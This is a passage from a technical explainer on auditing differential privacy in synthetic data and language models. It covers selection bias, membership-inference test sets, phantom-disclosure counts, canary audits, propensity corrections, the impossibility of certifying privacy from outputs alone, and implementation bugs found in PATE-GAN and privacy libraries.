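Attacks on the same table are not independent, because several of them measure nearly the same thing. This usually makes the combined false alarm rate lower than 49%, though the only upper limit that holds in every case is 13 × 5%, or 65%. But there are more tests than attacks. The benchmark ranked ten attacks but tried two of them at six neighbourhood sizes each, for a total of 20 configurations. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm 64% of the time.

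In the Gen-LRA paper, Ward and colleagues point out that an auditor who knows which records were in the training data can try every neighbourhood size with almost no extra computation and report the strongest result, which they say gives strictly tighter bounds. The bounds would be higher, but without a correction for choosing the strongest of many results, they would no longer hold at the stated confidence level.

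The simplest remedy is to name one attack before looking at any results. Another is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among the tests, so that each of the 13 attacks is tested at 5%/13, or 0.38%. This works regardless of how the attacks depend on one another. The auditor can also split the data, using one part to choose the most promising attack and the other to test it. The table below compares these options for an audit of ε = 1 with 100 canaries and a guess about each. The last column gives the chance of rejecting the hypothesis with the best attack if the mechanism is randomised response with ε = 1.5.

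| Procedure | Correct guesses needed to reject | Power |
|---|---|---|
| One attack, named in advance | 81 of 100 | 64% |
| Thirteen attacks with the Bonferroni correction | 85 of 100 | 24% |
| Choose the attack on 50 canaries, test it on the other 50 | 43 of 50 | 29% |

The first row applies if the hospital happened to name the best attack, and the last applies if it picked the best one from only 50 guesses. A hospital that could name the best attack in advance would do far better, but the simulation above suggests it often couldn't. It could improve its chances by trying the attacks on a pilot generator trained on other records and committing to the one that did best.

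### Selection bias in published audits

Choosing a threshold creates the same bias as choosing an attack. In *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) found that many published audits tried several thresholds or numbers of guesses and reported whichever gave the highest lower bound. They measured the effect by running 10,000 audits per setting on simulated Gaussian mechanisms with an ideal attack. At a nominal error rate of 5%, the reported bound exceeded the true value in up to 19.4% of audits.

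For a mechanism with μ = 2, the error rate rose from 1.8% with 100 runs of each kind to 8.9% with 1,000 and 19.4% with 10,000. With few runs, the margin for sampling error is wide enough to cover the bias from choosing among attacks. This bias had gone unnoticed because attacks on real models are usually too weak to push even an inflated bound above the proved limit.

Dorseuil and colleagues also repeated several earlier audits on real models and corrected the bounds. They included a many-run audit by Nasr and colleagues, whose attacker could see the model throughout training. These are some of the averages over 16 repetitions:

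| Audit repeated | Proved ε | Lower bound, uncorrected | Lower bound, best valid method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Nasr and colleagues | 16 | 14.08 | 11.95 |
| Steinke and colleagues | 1 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Steinke and colleagues | 8 | 3.57 | 3.09 |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | 1 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | 8 | 5.18 | 4.39 |

Bias accounts for only part of the difference, because the valid methods are also conservative. Their error rates in the simulations stayed below 0.5% when 5% was allowed, so better corrections should recover some of the loss. Even after correction, the whole-curve test gave higher bounds than the binomial test.

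Dorseuil and colleagues consider two other remedies. One puts a single margin of error around an attack's whole set of error rates, so that the auditor can pick any threshold afterwards. With 1,000 runs of each kind, the margin is 4.3 percentage points at every threshold, which is too wide to be useful for an attack with an FPR of 1%. This method also requires independent results, so it can't be used for one-run audits.

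The other remedy, K-fold selection, divides the results into several parts, for example five. The auditor chooses a threshold on one part, calculates a bound from the other four, and repeats this with each part in turn. The highest of the five bounds is valid if each calculation uses a fifth of the permitted error. K-fold selection raised the bounds by up to 40% in one earlier audit that had originally chosen its threshold on separate data. Dorseuil and colleagues recommend it as a default when the auditor doesn't know which method suits the problem. The auditor must still choose the method in advance, because reporting the best of several valid bounds is another form of selection.

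Their experiments cover thresholds and numbers of guesses, but K-fold selection works equally well for choosing among attacks. The auditor would pick an attack and its threshold on one part of the data and test the pair on the rest. The single-margin method is harder to extend because it covers every threshold of one attack but not several attacks at once.

### PATE-GAN's 19%

PATE-GAN is the only generator in the *Synth-MIA* benchmark with a differential privacy guarantee. On the ten datasets where the attacks worked best, the average TPR against PATE-GAN with ε = 1 was 19% with no false positives. Ward and colleagues conclude that even a cautious differentially private generator can leak.

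If the true FPR were zero, this would be a clear violation, since ε = 1 would then allow a TPR of at most δ. But an attack can have a substantial FPR and still make no false positives on a small sample. Two of the benchmark's datasets have 540 rows, which leaves 54 non-members after the split. An attack with a true FPR of 5.4% would make no false positives on 54 non-members about 5% of the time, and at that FPR, ε = 1 allows a TPR of nearly 15%.

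The dataset sizes that Ward and colleagues list allow the same calculation for the rest of the benchmark, which used at most 1,000 non-members per dataset. Here are the results for some of the sizes:

| Rows in dataset | Non-members | Highest FPR compatible with no false positives (95% confidence) | TPR allowed by ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 5.8% | 15.8% |
| 540 | 54 | 5.4% | 14.7% |
| 768 | 77 | 3.8% | 10.4% |
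| 1,000 | 100 | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 10,992 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.8% |

An observed TPR of 19% is above all of these limits, but it is uncertain too. On a 540-row dataset, it means the attack found about 82 of 432 members. If we treat the records as independent, the method for many-run audits gives a lower bound of 0.85 on ε, so the audit would not reject ε = 1, even if the auditor had chosen the attack in advance.

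The 19% is the average of the best attack's results on the ten worst of 48 datasets. Nobody had chosen that attack in advance, so the figure reflects two rounds of selection. The five random seeds don't help much, because they changed the generator but kept the same split of the data. An attack that gave low scores to all 54 non-members by luck could do so again with every seed.

The individual results had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, so at least one must have been about 35% or higher. On a 540-row dataset, a generator with ε = 1 would produce a result like that by chance in fewer than one attempt in 1,000. But with 20 configurations and 48 datasets, the benchmark made nearly 1,000 attempts for each seed.

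At an FPR of 10%, where chance has less effect, PATE-GAN's average TPR on its ten worst datasets was 29.8%. The limit for ε = 1 is 27.2%, and this gap of 2.6 percentage points would be within the margin of error even with 1,000 non-members.

Ward and colleagues do not name the ten datasets. They may well be mostly small, since fourteen of the study's datasets have 1,000 rows or fewer and small datasets tended to have the highest AUCs. In that case, the 19% is weak evidence against ε = 1. If some had thousands of rows, a TPR of 19% with no false positives would be very hard to reconcile with ε = 1, and a bug in the PATE-GAN code would be a plausible explanation. A fairer test would apply each dataset's winning attack and threshold, unchanged, to a generator trained on a new split.

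## The non-members an audit needs for comparison

The tests described so far assume that members and non-members come from the same population. That assumption is safe if the training records were chosen at random. If they were chosen some other way, such as by year of treatment, an attack may be able to separate the two groups without learning anything from the generator, and the audit's accuracy level no longer holds.

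### An audit as a controlled experiment

In *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, Cebere and colleagues compare ordinary audits to randomised clinical trials. A trial assigns the drug at random, so only the drug or chance can explain a difference in outcomes. In an audit, being in the training data corresponds to receiving the drug, and the attack's guesses are the outcome. Random assignment also justifies the one-run test's cap of e^ε / (1 + e^ε) on the success rate, which holds only because each example was as likely to be in the training data as not before the attacker saw the output.

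Suppose the hospital instead trains on patients treated before 2020 and uses patients treated in 2024 as its non-members. Its generator ignores the training file and draws every row from national statistics for 2018, so it leaks nothing. Because treatments have changed since then, the older patients resemble the synthetic ones more than the 2024 patients do, and an attack gets 55% of its guesses right. At 95% confidence, an audit would wrongly reject the hypothesis that the generator learned nothing from the training file (ε = 0) about 24% of the time with 100 independent guesses, and 93% of the time with 1,000. More guesses make this error more likely because they make it easier to detect the difference between the two groups of patients, which has nothing to do with training.

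A difference between the groups can also hide a leak. If the 2024 patients had more ordinary records than the members, many would have close synthetic neighbours. The attack would then produce more false positives, which could mask real copying of the members' records.

### Guesses made without the model

This mistake is best documented in research on large language models. Developers train these models once, at great expense, on much of the public web, so outsiders cannot repeat the training with some documents left out. Many researchers testing attacks therefore assembled sets of members and non-members after training. In WikiMIA, a widely used test set, the members are Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017 and the non-members are articles from 2023 onwards. The best published attack found 43.2% of the members at an FPR of 5%.

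Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, trained a simple classifier on the words in the articles and never consulted a language model. It found 94.7% of the members. Even a rule that labels an article a member if it mentions no date after 2022 found 52.3%. They beat the best published attack in the same way on all eight test sets they tried, including these:

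| Test set | FPR | TPR of best published attack | TPR of guesses without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Scientific papers, all years against one month | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Captioned images (LAION-MI) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Scientific papers, one month against the next | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The comparison slightly favours the classifiers that guess without the model, because they were trained on labelled members and non-members, which many attacks do not have. It also doesn't prove that the published attacks relied on dates or vocabulary, but they could have, so their scores on these test sets are not evidence that a model memorised anything.

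Several of the test sets came from researchers who had tried to remove such differences. Some of the researchers who wrote *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) had built one from Project Gutenberg books, matching members and non-members by original publication date. *SoK* reports that a classifier that used only the words in the books still reached an AUC of 0.997. The books had gone online at different times, and the standard text that Project Gutenberg adds to each one had changed. Cutting the first and last tenth of every book reduced the AUC only to 0.889, because the more recently digitised books contained less old-fashioned formatting and fewer racial slurs.

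### What is left after a fair split

A few developers set aside a random part of their data before training. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, used one such split to test five attacks on the Pythia models, a family of open language models. No attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any type of text except code from GitHub. They suggest this is because the models trained on an enormous amount of text, most of it only about once. In other models they studied, attacks worked better when training made more passes through the data. A hospital's generator may train on a few thousand records hundreds of times, so the Pythia results should not reassure its patients.

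Duan and colleagues also found that many non-members overlapped with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in held-out Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training data, as did 76.9% of those in held-out GitHub code. This overlap makes leaks harder to detect, though it does not cause false alarms when the split is random.

Deleting the non-members that overlap most with the training data can spoil a random split. If two nearly identical documents land on opposite sides of the split, the filter deletes the non-member and keeps the member, so the remaining non-members are unusually distinctive. Meeus and colleagues' word-only classifier reached an AUC of 0.86 on GitHub code when the split was strictly filtered, compared with 0.51 when it was unfiltered. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends removing duplicates from the whole collection before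 splitting it. A hospital would merge duplicate records and then toss one coin per patient, so that someone with three admissions does not end up on both sides.

Wang and colleagues found a way to get a fair comparison from models that are already trained. Developers usually shuffle the data before training, and some release copies of the model saved during training. For each copy, documents used before it was saved are members, and those later in the shuffled order are non-members. On Pythia, classifiers without access to the model had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51, as expected from a fair split. None of six published attacks did significantly better than chance on any of five model sizes. With a standard error of about 0.013, though, the experiment could easily have missed a true AUC of 0.52. Wang and colleagues also note that an attack that needs much more computation, because it trains many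 reference models, has since succeeded against language models.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, instead chose members of OLMo 2's training data to match the non-members in vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality. A word-only classifier then scored an average AUC of 0.50, while the best attack reached 0.68. Much of that success came from collections of mathematics problems, on which the more effective attacks averaged 0.86, compared with 0.59 on everything else. Matching removes only the differences that researchers think to measure, so these scores are less reliable than results from a random split.

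The same study shows that a poor comparison can either raise or lower an attack's AUC. Shi and colleagues replaced the matched members with ones drawn at random from the same sources, leaving the models and non-members unchanged. On web pages about mathematics, this raised the AUC of one attack by 0.29 and lowered that of another by 0.31. The largest change for any attack was 0.42. Because a mismatch does not always exaggerate leakage, an auditor cannot treat the result as a worst case.

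### Counting phantom disclosures

Amin and colleagues, a team at Google, built their audit of synthetic text around a random split. It needs no invented records, no access to the model and no extra training runs:

1. Toss a coin for each person's record to decide whether it goes into the training half or the holdout half.
2. Generate the synthetic text from the training half alone.
3. List the rare features in the two halves combined, meaning those that belong to exactly one record. A feature can be a personal detail, such as a phone number, or a string of 11 to 20 consecutive words.
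4. Find the rare features that reappear in the synthetic text, and count how many came from each half.

A match with the holdout half is a phantom disclosure, since the generator was not trained on that record. Step 3 counts rarity over both halves, and duplicates should be removed before the split, because a rule applied equally to both halves cannot favour either.

The split also deals with earlier exposure to the test data, which would ruin many other comparisons. Some of the data was public, so the language models that produced the synthetic text may have seen it during their original training. Because the coin tosses came later, any such exposure is equally likely to affect either half. The exposure produces more phantoms but doesn't bias the test.

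Under zero learning, each match is equally likely to come from either half. The matches are not independent, however, because all the features of one person's record stay together. If person i has d_i matched features, the number of training matches T is the sum of d_i over everyone whose coin came up heads. The test rejects zero learning at the 5% level if T is at least

½ · Σ d_i + √( ½ · ln(20) · Σ d_i² ).

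The first term is the expected number, and the second, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality, is an allowance for chance. Squaring the d_i makes the allowance larger when a few people account for most of the matches.

To test a positive ε, Amin and colleagues change only the first term, from ½ to e^ε / (1 + e^ε). Under ε-differential privacy, the expected share of training matches is at most this value, by the same argument as in the one-run audit.

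The split can be uneven. If each record has probability p of entering the training set, the highest expected share becomes p / (p + (1 − p) · e^(−ε)). A hospital could then train on 90% of its patients, but the cutoff for rejecting zero learning might be impossible to reach. If 100 matches came from 100 different patients, the allowance for luck would be about 12, which would put the cutoff at 102, more than the total number of matches. An exact binomial cutoff, valid when each patient has one match, would be 96.

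### 492 matches against 271

Amin and colleagues produced synthetic text in three ways. They asked Google's Gemini model to rewrite each record without personal details or copied sentences. They also trained a small open model, Gemma, further on the training half and sampled 100,000 new records from it. Finally, they repeated that training with DP-SGD at ε = 10. The data included invented financial documents (Finance), job postings, tweets and reader comments from the *New York Times*. Here are some of the results:

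| Synthetic text | Feature | Training matches | Holdout matches | Lower limit on training share | Zero learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job postings, rewritten | Personal details | 116 | 5 | 84% | Rejected |
| Finance, rewritten | Personal details | 17 | 14 | 32% | Not rejected |
| Tweets, rewritten | Word strings | 127 | 1 | 53% | Rejected |
| *Times* comments, rewritten | Word strings | 1,358 | 10 | 31% | Not rejected |
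| Finance, further training | Personal details | 492 | 271 | 59% | Rejected |
| Finance, DP-SGD | Personal details | 15 | 11 | 30% | Not rejected |
| Finance, DP-SGD | Word strings | 7,269 | 6,424 | 46% | Not rejected |

The lower limit is the training share that remains after subtracting the allowance for luck. The test rejects zero learning when it exceeds 50%.

The Finance case with further training had 763 matches. If the model had learned nothing, about 381.5 of them would be expected to come from the training half. The published limit of 59.0% implies an allowance of about 42 matches for luck, compared with 34 if every match had come from a different record. The cutoff is therefore about 423, and the observed 492 is well above it.

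The same counts give a lower bound on ε. If ε were 0.3, up to 57.4% of the matches, or 438, could be expected to come from the training half. Adding 42 gives a cutoff of 480, so the audit rejects ε = 0.3. With ε = 0.4, the cutoff is 499, and the audit does not reject. The verdict changes at

ε = ln(0.590 / 0.410) ≈ 0.36.

Without the allowance for luck, the ratio of 492 to 271 would correspond to an ε of 0.60.

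The holdout and training halves are about the same size, so roughly 271 of the 492 training matches would probably have appeared even if the model had learned nothing from those records. Training likely caused the other 221 or so. Without the holdout half, an auditor could not have told whether there was a leak at all, and counting every training match as leakage would have overstated it by more than a factor of two.

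(The paper's word-string results for the two Finance and Panorama models that had further training are unreliable. For Finance, it gives a lower limit of 83% on the training share, although only 58% of the matches came from the training half.)

### Why 1,358 against 10 was not enough

The test did not reject zero learning for the *Times* comments, even though they look like the clearest leak in the table, with more than 99% of the matches coming from the training half. The published limit implies an allowance for luck of about 937, which puts the cutoff at roughly 1,621 matches from the training half. There were only 1,368 matches in total, so the test could not have rejected zero learning even if all of them had come from that half.

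The allowance is so large because the matches were concentrated in very few comments. A copied passage of 100 words contains 855 different strings of 11 to 20 words, so one long quotation can supply hundreds of matches, all of which depend on the single coin toss that decided whether the comment went into the training half. Dividing the square of Σ d_i by Σ d_i² gives the number of equally weighted comments that would provide the same evidence, which is only about 3.2 here. If a generator had copied three comments by coincidence, all three would come from the training half one time in eight.

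This version of the test can reject zero learning at the 5% level only if the matches are equivalent to at least six equally weighted records. The tweet matches were equivalent to about seven, so 127 matches against 1 were enough to reject it.

The rewritten comments did leak information about the originals. When Amin and colleagues counted people instead of strings, so that a long quotation weighed no more than a short one, the string matches gave a lower bound on ε of 0.65. They also compared texts by meaning, using software that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. For the 5% of comments least like any others, they predicted that a comment was a member if some synthetic comment was close to it in meaning. This raised the lower bound to 5.28. In one example, a comment about drug money in Colombian football was reworded but kept the same three clubs and argument.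 Few word strings survived, but a reader who knew the original would recognise it.

A hospital should count patients as well as features and look for close matches in addition to exact copies. To avoid selection bias, it also has to choose its features and its threshold for a close match before it sees which records were members.

### Matches under differential privacy

The model trained with DP-SGD still produced text containing rare details from real records, but these details matched the training and holdout halves almost equally often. For personal details, Finance had 15 training matches and 11 holdout matches, while Panorama, a collection of posts by invented people, had 1 training match and 2 holdout matches. For word strings, Finance had 7,269 training matches and 6,424 holdout matches, and Panorama had 38 and 35. Panorama+, which contains the same people's profiles, had no matches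 of either kind.

A surplus of 845 Finance strings, which gives a training share of 53%, is well within the range of chance. By the same calculation as before, the Finance strings carry only as much evidence as about 280 equally weighted records. If the strings were independent, the surplus would be about seven standard deviations from an even split.

These counts are consistent with the proved guarantee but hardly test it, because even if all 26 matching personal details in Finance had come from the training half, the lower bound on ε would have been only about 1, compared with the guaranteed limit of 10. The comparison with ordinary training is more informative, since the number of matching personal details in Finance fell from 763 to 26 and the detectable imbalance between the halves disappeared.

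### Canaries in synthetic text

An auditor who cannot leave half the real records out of training can instead invent records, called canaries, and randomly choose which ones to include. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues developed such an audit for synthetic text in *The Canary's Echo* (2025), and Amin and colleagues repeated it on their own data. They made each of their 1,000 canaries by taking the first 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of a real record and having a language model add 30 more. They put 500 into the training data and left out the other 500.

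The attacker sees only the synthetic text. It builds a simple model of which words tend to follow which in that text, then checks how predictable each canary is under this model. Some canaries are predictable in any text, so the attacker adjusts each score using four reference models trained with different subsets of the canaries. An included canary may affect the word patterns in the synthetic text even if the generator never repeats it in full.

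On the rewritten data, this attack reached AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.53, while Amin and colleagues' comparison by meaning reached 0.52 to 0.93. The first range, though, measures how well an attacker can detect invented records, and the second how well it can detect the most unusual real ones. On Panorama+ after further training, the canary audit reached an AUC of 0.56, while the attacks on individual real records did no better than chance.

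The audit assumes that included and excluded canaries differ only by random assignment. This is easy to arrange, but an auditor who runs out of excluded canaries could easily spoil it by writing more with a different language model. The attack might then detect the difference in style, and the audit could fail a generator that should pass. Even with random assignment, a generator that learns nothing from the canaries may still expose patients with rare cancers.

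### Generated non-members

Sometimes the model is already finished and nobody kept a holdout set. For this case, *PANORAMIA* (Kazmi, Lautraite et al., 2024) proposes generating the non-members. The auditor might be one of several hospitals that contributed records to a shared model, and might want to know how exposed its patients are. It trains a generator on some of the records it contributed, produces artificial records that were not used to train the shared model, and pairs each with a contributed record that was not used to train the generator. A coin toss decides which record in each pair the attack must judge.

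The fair coin here chooses whether the attack sees a training record or an artificial one. It does not choose which records the model was trained on, so an attack can succeed either because the model leaks or because artificial records look artificial. Kazmi and colleagues therefore train a second classifier that sees the record but not the model, and they attribute only the attack's advantage over this baseline to leakage.

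Their analysis requires the generator to be c-close to the real data, which means that for every possible record x,

P_generated(x) ≥ e^(−c) · P_real(x).

The generator may produce some bad records, but it must not make any kind of real record too improbable. If the generator is c-close, the baseline's "member" guesses are right with probability at most e^c / (1 + e^c). If the audited model also comes from ε-differentially private training, the "member" guesses of an attack that uses the model are right with probability at most e^(c+ε) / (1 + e^(c+ε)). The audit estimates c from the baseline and c + ε from the attack, then subtracts the first from the second to estimate ε.

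For an image classifier trained for 100 passes through its data, the baseline gave a lower bound on c of 2.44, which corresponds to being right 92% of the time. The attack gave 3.60 for c + ε, or 97%. The difference, 1.16, is the estimate of ε. An ordinary one-run audit with real non-members gave 1.41, so the estimate was reasonable.

But 1.16 is not a lower bound on ε, as Kazmi and colleagues acknowledge, because the baseline shows only that c is at least 2.44. If a better classifier showed that c was 3, the audit would support an estimate of at most 0.60, and if c were 3.6, it would provide no evidence of leakage. A weak baseline can therefore make a private model appear to leak. Kazmi and colleagues tried to strengthen theirs, and in their experiments the estimates were usually lower than those obtained with real non-members.

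The method can also miss much of the leakage. For a small language model after 37 passes, it gave an estimate of 0.22, compared with 2.82 from the one-run audit. The artificial text was so easy to recognise that the baseline was right about 97% of the time, which left the attack little room to do better. Results on tabular data varied too much to be conclusive, so a hospital with tables of patient records should be especially cautious about relying on this method.

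### Correcting for membership that nobody randomised

In their zero-run audit, Cebere and colleagues allow members and non-members to differ and try to correct for the differences. The audit is meant for outsiders, such as a regulator examining a finished model, who know of some records that were in the training data and some that were not. In their medical analogy, it corresponds to an observational study rather than a trial.

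The correction uses a propensity score, a tool from medical statistics. For each record x, the score π(x) is the probability that a record with those features is a member, estimated without using the model. If coin tosses decide membership, π is ½ for every record. If the members are books from before 2020 and the non-members are books from after 2023, π is close to 1 for a book that reads like one from before 2020. A model whose outputs did not depend on its training data would then appear to leak unless the auditor accounted for π.

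Such a correction can use Bayes' rule. Suppose an attack labels certain records as members and is right about 95% of them, or odds of 19 to 1. If the coin had been fair, this would imply an ε of at least ln 19, or 2.94, before allowing for chance. But if π was 90% for these records, the odds were already 9 to 1. The model need only have raised them by a factor of 19/9, so the evidence supports an ε of at least ln(19/9), or just 0.75. Amin and colleagues use the same formula for uneven splits, except that here the probability varies from one record to the next.

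Cebere and colleagues develop two corrections. One adjusts each guess using its record's propensity score. The other treats the difference between the groups as if it were a second leak, added to the model's own, and removes its contribution from the total. The second is simpler to apply across a whole dataset, but it can be very conservative when the groups differ a lot.

Both depend on the propensity scores, which the auditor has to estimate. If the auditor put π at 80% in the example when it was really 90%, the bound would rise from 0.75 to 1.56, and the increase would wrongly count against the model. This error is easy to make with language models, because a model may assign low probability to a 2024 article simply because it had no training data about 2024. If the propensity model doesn't account for the article's date, the auditor would mistake that low probability for evidence about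 membership. Cebere and colleagues allow for some of the uncertainty by re-estimating the scores on many random resamples of the data, and they provide a check for rejecting bad propensity models. They also assume that the records are independent draws, which several articles about the same event would not be.

Even perfect scores don't help if the groups barely overlap. When π is 99.9%, an attack can be right 99.9% of the time even if the model leaks nothing. WikiMIA is close to this situation, since the words alone identify nearly all of its members. Cebere and colleagues used generated non-members, as PANORAMIA does, to keep the groups similar in experiments with image classifiers and a small language model. Their corrected audits still detected leakage, while uncorrected audits could report more leakage than had occurred.

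## What audits and differential privacy can each establish

Some generators come with a proof that they satisfy differential privacy. The proof sets an upper limit on leakage that holds against every attack, while an audit sets a lower limit based on the attacks the auditor tried. Suppose the hospital proves that its generator's ε is at most 10, and its attack gets 75 of 100 guesses right. At 95% confidence, the true ε is between 0.70 and 10. A better proof could lower the upper limit, but failed attacks cannot, no matter how many there are. A better attack could raise the lower limit, as *Empirical Privacy Evaluations of Generative and Predictive Machine Learning Models* (Hafner and Sun, 2024) points out.

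### When proofs and audits agree or conflict

There are four possible combinations:

| | Audit rejects the bound | Audit accepts the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the bound | The proof, the program or the audit contains a mistake, or the audit has raised a false alarm | The bound holds if the program matches the proof, and the audit is some evidence that it does |
| No proof | The generator leaks more than the bound allows, barring a false alarm | The auditor's attacks found no violation, but other attacks might |

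A proof applies to an idealised procedure, whereas an audit tests the program the hospital actually ran. If the two conflict, the hospital should repeat the audit with fresh canaries to rule out a false alarm, then look for a bug. If they agree, the result is more reassuring when the audit had a good chance of catching likely bugs. Without a proof, an accept verdict could be out of date as soon as someone publishes a stronger attack.

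An attack can also be very successful without contradicting the proof. Suppose the hospital has proved ε = 10 and its attack gets 95 of 100 guesses right. The audit rejects the hypothesis of zero learning beyond reasonable doubt, but its lower bound on ε is only about 2.2. A guarantee of ε = 10 would even allow an attack that finds 99.99% of members at an FPR of 0.1%.

Refuting a claim of ε = 10 with an audit would also be very hard, because a one-run audit would need about 66,000 guesses, all correct. The hospital could therefore have a valid proof and pass its audit while the insurer identifies nearly all of the hospital's cancer patients.

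### Leaks too rare to observe

An auditor who sees only a mechanism's inputs and outputs can't certify that it is differentially private. Suppose the hospital's generator publishes the whole patient list in one run out of a billion, and otherwise draws its rows from national statistics. With δ = 0, this generator isn't differentially private for any finite ε, because the applicant can appear on the list only if her record is in the data. But an auditor who runs it 1,000 times has only a one in a million chance of seeing the list. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need three billion runs, which would take about 340,000 years at an hour each.

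Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, proved that for δ = 0, no finite number of runs is enough for a test that must accept every ε-private mechanism and reject every mechanism that exceeds ε by a chosen margin, each with probability at least 2/3. Such a test would be an audit with a low accuracy level but guaranteed power against all large violations.

Their proof uses two mechanisms that nearly always produce the same ordinary output. They differ only in how often they produce one rare output. Here is a version for ε = 1:

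| Chance of the rare output | Without the applicant's record | With her record |
|---|---|---|
| Private mechanism | 0.76 in a billion | 2.1 in a billion |
| Violating mechanism | 0.76 in a billion | 0.000000004 in a billion |

The private mechanism satisfies ε = 1, while the violating one has an ε of 19. If the auditor runs either mechanism a million times on each dataset, there is a more than 99% chance that every run will give the ordinary output. Running the mechanisms more often doesn't solve the problem, because for any number of runs there is another pair of mechanisms whose rare output the auditor would probably never see.

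If δ is above zero, a finite test exists, because δ allows for rare failures. The generator that publishes its patient list once in a billion runs satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁹. But an auditor needs on the order of 1/δ² runs to detect violations about as small as δ. Gilbert and McMillan consider a δ of about 10⁻⁸ typical, which would mean about 10¹⁶ runs. The number of runs also grows almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs, which has more than 3,000 digits for a table of 1,000 patients with ten yes-or-no columns.

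Checking only one pair of neighbouring datasets cannot establish differential privacy, which has to hold for every pair. Zhu, Dong and Wang (2021) show in *Optimal Accounting of Differential Privacy via Characteristic Function* that some mechanisms have no single worst pair, and that the most revealing pair can depend on ε. Their paper is about privacy accounting, which calculates a guarantee from the known workings of a mechanism. Mahloujifar and colleagues cite it when they say that researchers generally think this calculation is impossible for someone who sees only the outputs. Gilbert and McMillan's theorem supports that view more directly.

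*On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) reports that no procedure can catch every violation of differential privacy with δ = 0, even if it never has to confirm that the property holds. Audits can still refute particular claims because they don't have to catch every violation.

Gilbert and McMillan also prove that verifying privacy is at least as hard as breaking it. Suppose a privacy test needed only 100 outputs from each of two datasets. An attacker who had 100 outputs, and wanted to know whether they came from data that included the applicant, could generate 100 more from the data without her and run the test on both sets. The test would probably accept if both sets came from the same data, since her record could not cause any difference between them, and would probably reject if they came from different data and her record's effect broke the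 bound. The result would therefore suggest to the attacker whether her record was included. A mild violation gives an attacker little evidence, so an auditor, like an attacker, needs many outputs to find it.

They conclude that either the auditor must settle for a weaker guarantee or the developer must reveal more about the mechanism. If the developer gives the probability of every output, the auditor can check those probabilities in a finite number of runs, provided no output is too rare. This is impractical for synthetic data because there are far too many possible tables, so an auditor would do better to ask for the source code.

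### Six versions of PATE-GAN

PATE-GAN, the differentially private generator in the *Synth-MIA* benchmark, shows how much a program can differ from what its proof describes. It divides the training records among several "teacher" models, which learn to tell real records from generated ones. The teachers vote on whether each generated record looks real, the software adds noise to the vote count, and a "student" model learns from the noisy results. The generator learns only from the student. Each patient's record goes to only one teacher, so it can change at most one vote, and the noise is meant to hide that change.

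Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, audited six public implementations of PATE-GAN, three of them by some of its original developers. They set ε = 1 and used attacks that relied only on the synthetic data. One test used an artificial dataset of four identical records, plus one very different record as the target. The other used a real cervical cancer dataset, with a target chosen from 64 unusual patients. For each test, they trained each implementation 2,000 times, with and without the target. In both tests, all six had an empirical ε well above 1.

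Ganev and colleagues then looked for the causes and found 19 privacy violations:

| Violation | Implementations affected |
|---|---|
| Teachers' data not properly separated | 4 |
| Column ranges taken directly from the private data | 4 |
| Wrong noise | 3 |
| Mistakes in tracking the privacy budget | 3 |
| No teachers at all, just one model that sees every record | 2 |
| Wrong scale for δ | 2 |
| Exact label counts used in generation | 1 |

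They also found five bugs that did not affect privacy. Some of the violations came from tiny coding errors. The first public release, for instance, used a Python bitwise operator where it needed the exponentiation operator. A later release divided the data correctly, but an indexing mistake then gave every teacher the same part.

PATE-GAN's proof may also be wrong. The SmartNoise library's implementation failed both tests, even though the only violation on the list made it overstate ε, which should have made it stop training early and leak less. Ganev and colleagues suggest that the cause may be differences between PATE-GAN and PATE, the earlier method it is based on.

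The leaks also made PATE-GAN look more useful than it was. Ganev and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic data from the first release and measured how far their AUC exceeded chance. On average, this margin was about 25% smaller than in the original paper. When they gave the generator the exact label counts from the private data, the shortfall dropped to about 3%.

The developers received a report of the violations in June 2024, but none had been fixed by February 2025. Such bugs may have contributed to PATE-GAN's high TPR in the *Synth-MIA* benchmark.

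### Bugs in privacy libraries

The replay tool that Cebere and colleagues ran on open-source privacy libraries found three kinds of bug. They reported 13 violations, although their table of results lists only 12:

- In six cases, code that should have ignored the private data depended on it. The dpmm library, for example, took the range of each column from the data, so one patient aged 104 could change the range.
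- They classify four cases as sensitivity errors, in which a program underestimates how much one record can change a result. A generator in the Private-PGM library used a value of 2 where the correct one was 4. The original research code had it right, so the mistake probably crept in when someone moved the code to the library.
- In two cases, the noise was wrong for the claimed ε. MOSTLY AI's generator ran two private steps on the same column but counted the cost of only one, so the true ε could be double the reported one.

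One of the four sensitivity cases, in SmartNoise SQL, was really an accounting mistake that overstated the privacy loss. It made results less accurate than necessary but did not leak data.

Cebere and colleagues stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so those implementations may contain more. They found no bugs in the parts they tested in several other libraries, including OpenDP and JAX Privacy, but they warn that this doesn't prove those libraries correct. The tool could miss a bug that appears only with certain data or in one run out of 10,000.

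Some programming tools can prove that code is differentially private, but they usually require developers to rewrite it in a specialised language. Annamalai and colleagues add that such tools assume the basic noise-adding functions are correct, even though rounding in computer arithmetic can make those functions leak information.

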